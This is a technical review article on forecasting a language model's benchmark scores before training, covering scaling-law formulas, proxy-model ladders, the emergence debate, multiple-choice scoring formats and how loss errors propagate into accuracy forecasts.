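# Forecasting a language model's task performance before it is trained

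## What is forecast, and from what evidence

Performance forecasting is the attempt to predict how well a large language model will do on benchmarks before it is trained. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with known answers, and a model's result on one is its downstream score. Since a large training run is too expensive to repeat, forecasters use evidence from smaller models that they train themselves or from models that other developers have already released. The target run is the large run whose outcome they want to predict. Proxy runs are the smaller runs they do themselves, and a ladder is a planned series of proxy runs at increasing scale.

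Forecasts depend on the well-established finding that models' average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers train larger models on more text. Researchers can extend this curve well beyond their largest training run. The error is much less closely related to benchmark scores, which causes most of the difficulty in forecasting task performance.

### Training and its cost

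A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers, or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The recipe is everything about training except its scale, including the data, the architecture, the optimizer and its schedule, and the post-training.

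Researchers measure the scale of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it takes. A simple rule gives a good estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, sets out. That makes two operations plus four, or six per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is

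C ≈ 6ND,

an estimate that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied it to a version of the open model OLMo 2 with 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. Six times 6.89 × 10^9 times 3.95 × 10^12 comes to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. For a model of this shape, reading 4,096 tokens at a time, attention adds about 8 percent to the rule's estimate. A forecaster also has to count N consistently, either with or without the embedding parameters that turn tokens into vectors. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) confirmed experimentally in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this choice can account for a well-known disagreement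 between two early scaling laws.

### The loss and its power law

Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5 percent. Loss is also reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

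A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or score to compute, parameters or data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the usual one for loss:

L(C) = aC^b + c,

with b negative, so that the first part shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss. Nobody could predict every next word of a text, however good their model of the language, and c stands for that remaining uncertainty. Leaving it out is a serious mistake: Barkeshli and colleagues found that a fit without it can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

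Two runs with the same compute can differ in how they divide it between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with both:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for using only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. They fitted the constants to more than 400 runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula to 240 of those data points, which they read off a published figure, because the original optimization had stopped too early. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

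For the 7-billion-parameter model, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.18 + 0.05, or 2.05 nats. This is only an illustration, because the constants were fitted to another laboratory's data and tokens and should not be expected to match OLMo 2. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, the predicted loss falls to 1.92. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it to 1.86. Each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, and most of what remains is the 1.82 nats that no amount of training removes.

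Researchers still dispute why the loss should follow a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, propose a mechanism for the case where the amount of training data limits performance. The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β (a different β from the one above). A model can learn a connection only if it stands out from the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training tokens. More data therefore lets the model use a longer stretch of preceding text, up to about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token by a power law with exponent γ, so the excess loss is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)). The team measured both exponents on two text collections, and the predicted slope matched the loss curves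 of small models they trained on the same text.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on random walks over a graph, data with no power laws in it, and the loss still fell as a power law. The statistics of language therefore cannot fully explain why loss follows a power law. The curve is an empirical regularity with some promising theory behind it, and forecasters still need to test how far it holds beyond the existing runs.

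### Why a known loss does not give the score

A typical benchmark question, from the common-sense test HellaSwag, describes a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, then offers four possible endings. In the format that Bhagia and colleagues used, the evaluator computes the model's error on each ending and counts the one with the lowest error as the model's answer. The score is the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25 percent, the chance level. Another benchmark, HumanEval, has the model write short Python functions, and its score is a pass rate.

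Predicting a benchmark score from loss is difficult partly because the loss averages over all kinds of text, while a benchmark draws on a narrow part of what a model has learned. A model can get better at predicting news reports and recipes without getting better at arithmetic. Accuracy can also hide gradual improvement, because it counts only whether the model's top choice is right. Suppose a model gives the right ending a probability of 10 percent and its favourite wrong ending 30 percent. If training raises the right ending to 25 percent and the wrong one stays at 30, the score on that question is still zero. It changes only when the right ending becomes the most probable. This happens on a large scale in Delphi, a series of models from the open research project Marin. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of these models,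 accuracies stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP even where the underlying probabilities are improving smoothly.

Post-training is a third obstacle, and it matters more than it used to. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, but the leading models now gain capability from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss does not measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares OpenAI's models by pretraining loss and by Anthropic's index of general capability. Because of reinforcement learning, o1 has a higher index value than GPT-4o (142.5 against 127) at the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 has a higher index value than GPT-4.5 (149 against 137) despite a clearly higher loss (0.902 against 0.876).

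It is less clear how well loss predicts task performance among models that have only been pretrained. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of several sizes that stretched a limited supply of data in different ways, and all of them fell on a single curve from validation loss to benchmark results. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost identical loss differed substantially on tasks, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls the correlation surprisingly strong but "far from absolute". These findings are compatible if the single curve holds within a family of similar training recipes and shifts when the recipe changes. The single-curve result also concerns an average over five accuracy benchmarks, which can follow a curve even if the individual benchmarks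 do not.

### Who wants the forecast

Developers want forecasts mainly to choose a training recipe. They cannot try ten mixtures of training data at full scale, so they try them on small models and train the large model on the winner, a practice that *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes as ubiquitous. In the best-known success, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their loss formula and used two related methods. The results implied that the compute behind Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have been better used to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as many tokens. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. Such a decision requires only the order of the candidates, so the predicted scores can all be too high as long as the best recipe still ranks first.

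Justifying the cost of a training run requires more from a forecast, because the predicted level now matters. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, write that decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars rest on loss forecasts. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), called this predictability "a powerful tool for driving investment", because it lets a team propose an expensive run with reasonable confidence that it will produce something valuable.

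The remaining use is preparing safeguards. If a developer knows before training that a model will probably be able to do something dangerous, it can have its tests, security and restrictions ready in time. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in November 2026 and proposed perplexity as a measure to "inform shared safety standards", in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits in terms of loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including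 that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The direction of a forecast's error also matters for safeguards, because a forecast that is too low leaves the developer unprepared.

### Three situations

The methods open to a forecaster depend on the available evidence. The best-placed forecasters can train a ladder, which is a series of small models of increasing size. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. The models had the same architecture and data mixture as the target runs, so differences between them reflect scale almost entirely. Training the whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 3 percent of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter target model. Usually only developers and well-funded research groups can work this way.

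Forecasters who can't train their own ladder of models can use public models instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that most researchers lack the compute for a ladder, and that the developers of open models typically release only three to five sizes of each, too few for a reliable curve. Pooling models from different developers gives many more points; Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families. But training recipes differ between families. One family may need 10^23 FLOP to reach the performance another reaches with 10^22, so compute alone can't serve as a common scale, and the forecaster has to find another.

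Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance on a task, such as 25 percent on four-option questions. More proxy runs do not help, because chance-level scores do not show where improvement will begin. The scale or loss at which scores first rise above chance is called the emergence point, and forecasting it requires a finer measure of progress than the score itself. This case also matters most for safeguards, because the dangerous skills developers most want to foresee are those no model yet has.

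### Forecasting a run and forecasting a date

These forecasts predict what a model would score if it had a given number of parameters, number of training tokens and training recipe. They apply regardless of when, or whether, the developer starts the run.

People often ask instead what the best AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, and they usually answer by plotting the best scores against time. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. It found that the top score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Such a trend depends on how much money developers spend, how fast their recipes improve and when they choose to release models. If any of these changes, the trend can change too, without any loss curve showing it in advance.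 Epoch AI found one such change in April 2024, after which the top score rose almost twice as fast as before. Extending the earlier line would have badly underestimated the top scores in 2025, though a forecast for a particular pretraining run with a known recipe could still have been right.

Run forecasts can help produce date forecasts, but only when combined with a guess about who will train which models and when. That guess is often less reliable than the run forecast.

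### Distance and error

Forecasting methods can be compared by their extrapolation distance, which is the compute of the target run divided by that of the largest run used for the fit. The largest run in the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues trained a 1.28-billion-parameter model on 256 billion tokens, using about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the distance to their 7-billion-parameter target is about 80. The 3 percent mentioned above is the compute for the whole ladder, not just its largest run. The distance was about 300 for Delphi and at least 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

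A formula can fit existing runs well and still extrapolate badly, so the distance in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones matters. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to all of the original runs at fixed compute budgets, and it matched them well. When they fitted it only to the runs that used the least compute, leaving a fiftyfold gap before the runs to be predicted, its predictions were worse, and they worsened further as the gap widened. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for batch size, predicted better across gaps of up to 1,000-fold, though on models of no more than 2 billion parameters.

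The forecast error is the gap between the predicted and the actual result. For accuracies, authors report either the absolute error, in percentage points, or the relative error, as a percentage of the actual score, and the two are easy to confuse. If the forecast is 52 percent and the model scores 50, the absolute error is 2 points and the relative error is 4 percent. At an actual score of 10 percent, the same 2 points are a relative error of 20 percent.

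A small percentage difference in loss can be misleading, because so much of the loss is irreducible. For the 7-billion-parameter example, the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give 1.99 nats and the refitted ones give 2.05. The difference is only 3 percent, but under the refitted formula, getting from 2.05 down to 1.99 would take roughly six times the compute. Delphi's preregistered forecast missed the final loss of the largest run by less than 0.2 percent, which is precise even when judged by the compute needed to close the gap.

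A forecaster's stated uncertainty cannot replace a measured error. Standard confidence intervals assume that the fitted formula is correct. In simulations, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that these intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the target lies beyond the range of the data used to fit the formula.

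## Choosing a score that can be extrapolated

A forecaster first has to decide which score to predict, because one model's answers to a benchmark can be scored in several ways. Some scores improve steadily as training compute grows, while others stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. The choice matters most for small proxy runs, because their accuracy is often noisy or at chance level, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out.

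| Score | What it measures | Main drawback for extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of multiple-choice questions where the model prefers the right option | Depends on the wrong options too |
| Exact match | Share of written answers identical to the reference answer | One wrong token spoils the whole answer |
| Pass rate | Share of generated programs that pass the tests | Often zero for small models |
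| Log pass rate | Logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems | Undefined for a problem the model never solves |
| Probability of the correct answer | Probability the model gives to the text of the right answer | Ignores the wrong options |
| Bits per byte on the correct answer | Negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes | Ignores the wrong options |

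Bits per byte is the least familiar of these scores, but many forecasting methods rely on it. In the HellaSwag question about the dog and the bucket, the right ending, which is 42 bytes long, is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." A model that gives this ending a probability of 2^−42, about one in 4.4 trillion, scores 1 bit per byte. A better model that gives it 2^−21, about one in two million, scores 0.5. Bhagia and colleagues average this score over a benchmark and call the result the task loss. They divide by bytes instead of tokens to reduce the influence of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

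*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists as a myth the idea that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, which still has some influence. The score can therefore mislead, as in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), where billion-parameter models that read raw bytes reached lower bits per byte than ordinary token-based models but did worse on benchmarks. A ladder avoids this problem if all its models share a tokenizer and a training objective, but comparisons between different developers' models often don't meet this condition.

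### How steady progress turns into a jump

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Its exact-match score is about 3 percent when p is 0.7, 35 percent when p is 0.9, and 82 percent when p is 0.98. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.98 adds 47 points to the score, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3. A model at 0.5 would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a benchmark of 200 questions. A forecaster with proxy runs at 0.5 and 0.7 would see scores of 0 and 3 percent and have little reason to expect 82 percent from a model at 0.98.

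The average number of wrong tokens per answer changes much more steadily, from 5 to 3, 1 and then 0.2. Taking logarithms also helps, because the logarithm of exact match, p^10, is ten times the logarithm of p. The negative logarithm of p is the loss on one token, so the negative logarithm of exact match falls in proportion to the loss. The log pass rate, which OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's results on coding problems, is based on the same reasoning.

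However, an average log pass rate does not convert back into an average pass rate without further information. A model that solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both 30 percent of the time, but the first model's average pass rate is 50 percent and the second's is 30 percent.

### The dispute over emergence

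*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, and said that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolation from the smaller models alone. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the reported jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of score.

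They start from a per-token loss that falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the probability of K correct tokens in a row is roughly that probability to the power K. This is the ten-token example with per-token accuracy depending on model size. They concede that tokens are not independent, but the resulting curves look very much like the published jumps. A jump can look even sharper if the test set is too small to distinguish a tiny score from zero, or if there are too few large models to fill in the curve.

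Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92 percent of the abilities that Jason Wei had listed as emergent. The team also created a jump where nobody had reported one, by taking image models whose reconstruction error fell smoothly and counting only the images with an error below a cutoff.

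The arithmetic result is the most convincing because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed, but it rests on four model sizes and on tasks where partial credit is easy to define. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still saw jumps with a continuous, probability-based score on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They cite similar findings by Du and colleagues. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" and calls one of the thresholds in the BIG-Bench analysis notably strict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some reported jumps are artefacts of measurement, and leave open whether others are real.

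There is also the practical objection that users often care about the discontinuous score itself, as Snell and colleagues note. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, and a developer preparing safeguards needs to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task, not just how close it comes. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate the smooth score and then convert it to the discontinuous one, which can magnify errors. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 when the true value is 0.98 will get an exact match of 60 percent instead of 82.

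### Why the wrong options matter

Multiple-choice answers need a different explanation, since a model can lose a question without getting any particular token wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from the model's raw output to its accuracy. They used five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation has four stages:

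1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of all the text it could produce.
2. Convert the logarithm into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share among them.
4. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

For each question, the team measured how strongly the result at each stage correlated with training compute across the models of a family. A correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always went with a better result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Converting logarithms into probabilities did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing by the total for the listed options cut the share of questions above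 0.75 to about 40 percent, and the final step to accuracy reduced the correlations further. The correlations declined in the same order in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark and model family tested with one measure of correlation, and in at least 90 percent with another.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to extrapolate because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.0010 and the three wrong ones 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002. The right answer has half of the total, so the model chooses it. A larger model might give the right answer 0.004, one wrong answer 0.006 and the other two 0.001 each. The probability of the right answer has quadrupled, but its share of the total has fallen to a third, and the model now gets the question wrong. A share above one half guarantees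 a correct answer, but below that the outcome depends on how the rest is divided. With a share of 0.4, the model is right if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, and wrong if one of them has the whole 0.6.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can change the answer to one question and have no effect on another. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the true answer. It had removed apparent jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models in the 2023 study, but here it did not restore the lost correlation with compute, so a smooth score can still be hard to predict.

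To fix this, they suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. This might work because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. But among cases where the right answer has the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude, and the team did not test whether such trends would predict a larger model's results.

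The correlations are also for single questions, whereas a forecaster usually wants the average over a benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues predicted average accuracy to within 2 points on four of their eight tasks using only the loss on right answers. Within one training recipe, then, the loss on wrong answers can apparently vary regularly enough to be left out. Including wrong answers can even make the forecast worse. Switching to a loss that took account of them raised the relative error for the team's 7-billion-parameter model from 1.3 to 18.3 percent on MMLU, though it reduced the error from 9.4 to 5.4 percent on ARC-Easy.

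### Ranked and lettered answers

Evaluators can put a multiple-choice question to a model in two formats. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, includes an example question about the main material of the Earth's core, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options. In the ranked format, also called cloze and described earlier for HellaSwag, the prompt contains only the question. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options as A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters.

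Small models can handle the ranked format because it resembles pretraining. They only have to assign "iron" a higher probability than "quartz" as the continuation. The lettered format also requires a model to match its answer to a letter in the prompt and produce that letter, which it can fail to do even if it has learned what the Earth's core is made of. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through training and found that its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its ranked score was already informative. Of 15 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the weakest eight scored close to chance on lettered ARC-Challenge but above chance on the ranked version. Bhagia and colleagues forecast ranked accuracy because they estimated that lettered ability starts at several billion parameters, well above the 1.3 billion of their largest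 proxy runs.

Strong models score higher when they answer with a letter than when the options are ranked by probability. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent on the lettered version of ARC-Challenge and 69.0 percent on the ranked version. The ranked format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the answer's probability. Evaluators correct for length by dividing the log probability by the number of characters or tokens. For unusually worded answers, they may instead compare the answer's probability with and without the question. These corrections can change which option ranks first, so a forecaster has to use the same one for every model.

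The OLMES standard is to test each model in both formats and keep the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows it. This is reasonable for comparing finished models, but it can spoil a forecast. The small models would get ranked scores and the target run would get a lettered one, so the curve would be fitted to one measure and checked against another. A forecaster should keep to one format, and should not present a ranked forecast as a prediction of the lettered score that the developer will probably publish.

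### Which score for which task

The best direct comparison of scores for small models comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose training data. The study trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. It then measured how often a small model's score correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for the billion-parameter model. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the ranked format, the probability of the correct answer predicted this at least as well as any other score at most small sizes. When the small runs used at least a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and other scores that penalize probability on wrong options tended to do better.

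For multiple-choice tasks, this favours the ranked format and a score based on the correct answer, with more weight given to accuracy as the proxy runs approach the target in size. The study tested only whether small models ranked the collections correctly, so a forecaster who needs the accuracy itself still has to convert the score to accuracy and check the conversion. For short written answers such as sums, token edit distance or bits per byte will show progress long before exact match does.

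For code, the log pass rate suits problems that the proxy runs sometimes solve. If they solve none, the forecaster can instead measure the probability the model assigns to a reference solution. When Magnusson and colleagues made this change on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, their choices went from little better than guessing to about 80 percent correct. *Signal and Noise* also found that bits per byte brought large improvements on tasks that small models cannot do, mostly those where the model has to write out its answer.

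The results for mathematics were less encouraging. On two benchmarks of worked problems, no score from the small models predicted which collection would give the large model higher accuracy. Predictions were right more than 80 percent of the time only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer, which is little help in forecasting how many problems it will solve.

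When the decision depends on complete success, as it does for safeguards, forecasters have to predict the pass rate itself, even if another score is easier to extrapolate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo advise using a large test set in such cases, because it takes several thousand attempts to distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand from one that never succeeds.

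## Predicting the loss first, then the score

In the two-step method, the forecaster predicts a loss from the scale of the target run, then predicts the score from that loss. The method goes through the loss because losses change more smoothly with scale than accuracies and pass rates do. The developers of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Delphi have used it to forecast benchmark results.

The method extrapolates furthest when predicting loss from compute, where the evidence is most regular. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss only from 2.05 to 1.92 nats, so the curve from loss to score has to extend only a little beyond the proxy runs. Accuracy can still rise a lot over that short range, which causes most of the method's difficulties.

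### Designing the ladder

The forecaster begins by choosing the sizes of the proxy runs and how long to train each one. Both have to vary so that the fit can separate the effect of more parameters from that of more tokens. A common rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Many developers train for much longer than that, a practice known as over-training, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had about 570 tokens per parameter. Bhagia and colleagues trained their proxy runs on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, so the target exceeded the proxy runs in tokens per parameter as well as in compute.

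Proxy runs also need settings that suit their size. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the rule that the Marin project fitted for its largest model:

learning rate = 0.0876 × (training tokens)^−0.346 × (model width)^−0.345 × √(tokens per batch).

This is the learning rate for the Adam optimizer, which updates some of the parameters. Muon, which updates most of the rest, uses a rate 13/3 times as high. At a fixed batch size, doubling the training tokens lowers both rates by about 21 percent, and doubling the model's width has almost the same effect. If the learning rates are well chosen for the proxy runs but not for the target run, the target will perform worse than forecast even if the loss formula is right.

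Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the middle of a long run is therefore worse than the final model of a shorter run trained on the same number of tokens, so Bhagia and colleagues gave every proxy run its own complete learning-rate schedule. Their 7-billion-parameter target had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens of a schedule planned for 5 trillion. To make it comparable with the ladder, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate.

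Some problems appear only in long runs. Marin found that loss blew up when it over-trained models without a small penalty that keeps their raw output values from growing too large. A ladder of only short runs could miss such a fault and produce a confident forecast for a run that would fail.

Finding good settings can take more compute than training the ladder. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, first trained 435 small models with different shapes and settings, kept those with the lowest loss for their compute, and chose four configurations that followed the overall trend. They removed a group of models that did better than the trend, suspecting that these had benefited from more optimization steps than their neighbours. They give evidence for this explanation, but such decisions let researchers choose the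 points that make a curve look good. Bhagia and colleagues avoided the search by fixing four model sizes and working out the other settings from those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

### From scale to loss

For the first step, forecasters generally use the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Bhagia and colleagues assumed that task loss has the same form, and fitted the five constants separately for each task. With 16 proxy runs, the fitted curve differed from the measured losses by an average of 0.2 to 1.2 percent, depending on the task. For this step they used only the end of each run, averaging its last five checkpoints to reduce noise.

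The simplest alternative is to use compute as the only input. This works if every run divides its compute between parameters and tokens in about the same way, but it gives the same forecast for a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer with the same compute. Bhagia and colleagues found that it fitted the ladder worse on every task, but its forecasts were not always worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error in the predicted task loss rose from 1.3 to 4.3 percent on MMLU but fell from 13.3 to 5.3 percent on ARC-Easy. A formula with more constants can fit the small runs more closely and still extrapolate less well.

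Gadre and colleagues kept both inputs but rewrote the formula in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, the number of parameters is √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is √(CM/6). If α and β are equal, substituting these into the formula gives

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η, where η = α/2.

The assumption is reasonable, since the refitted constants quoted earlier are close, at α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The formula implies that over-training changes how high the loss is but not how fast it falls with compute. If the irreducible loss is subtracted and the remainder is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, each value of M should give a straight line, and the lines should be parallel. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 411 million parameters and between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter. This let them fit the four constants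 to only five runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. Five runs can barely test a formula with four constants, so the evidence for it comes mainly from its predictions for larger models.

The forecaster also has to choose which loss to predict. Loss on ordinary text is easy to measure, and one fitted curve can serve every benchmark. Task loss is closer to what the benchmark tests, but it needs a separate curve for each task and is noisier when there are few questions. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on C4, a collection of web text, the relative error of the final accuracy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.9 to 1.4 percent on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent on HellaSwag.

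They still recommend task loss as the default. MMLU and HellaSwag have at least five times as many questions as their other tasks, so results on those two are the least affected by chance, and both favour task loss. C4 may also contain text similar to these benchmarks, in which case it would be a poorer guide to tasks in other fields. Task loss is a sensible default for a new benchmark, but the ARC results are a reason to calculate both forecasts and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

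### From loss to score

For a single multiple-choice task, the second step usually fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L0))).

With a positive and k negative, b is the accuracy of a model with very high loss, which should be close to chance level, and a + b is the highest accuracy the curve allows. L0 is the loss at the midpoint, and the size of k determines how steep the curve is there. The curve has this shape because a model with a very high loss on the right answers can only guess, while one with a very low loss answers nearly every question correctly.

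Intermediate checkpoints are more useful here than in the first step. Bhagia and colleagues found that models with the same task loss tended to have about the same accuracy, whatever their size or stage of training. This let them use about 1,400 checkpoints from their 16 runs. They discarded the first tenth of each run, which was especially noisy, and smoothed the rest with a moving average over five checkpoints. The 1,400 checkpoints carry much less information than 1,400 separate models would, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are almost the same model.

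They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100 percent accuracy. Small models often cover only the lower part of the S-shaped curve, and many different upper parts would fit their results equally well. The extra point fixes where the curve ends, but not its shape between the small models and that endpoint, where the target run usually falls.

Gadre and colleagues used a different curve because they were predicting an average over many tasks. They found that the average error rate, meaning the share of questions answered wrongly, followed

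Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss and k and γ are fitted constants. A sigmoid flattens as accuracy approaches its maximum, but this curve keeps getting steeper as the loss falls, until the loss reaches its irreducible minimum. It may describe models that are still far from perfect very well, but it is unlikely to hold for benchmarks that the target run will nearly solve.

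The second step often needs stronger models than the first, because weak models score too close to chance to show how the score changes with the loss. Gadre and colleagues added a model with 1.4 billion parameters for the second fit, which raised the total compute more than tenfold, from 2.4 × 10^19 to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A forecaster who can predict the loss from very small runs may therefore still lack the models needed to predict the score.

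### How errors pass through the chain

To complete the forecast, the forecaster puts the predicted loss into the second formula. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option task runs from 25 to 100 percent, with a steepness of 10 and a midpoint at 0.90 bits per byte:

Acc(L) = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.90))).

If the first step predicts a task loss of 0.80, the forecast accuracy is 79.8 percent. If the model's actual task loss is 0.82, its accuracy will be 76.7 percent. The forecast is then 3 points too high, even though the sigmoid is exactly right and the predicted loss is off by only 2.5 percent.

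The effect of such an error on the predicted accuracy depends on where the target run falls on the curve. At the midpoint, the slope is a quarter of the curve's height times its steepness, or 0.75 × 10 / 4 = 1.875, so a loss error of 0.02 shifts the prediction by 3.75 percentage points. Near either end of the curve, the same error makes almost no difference.

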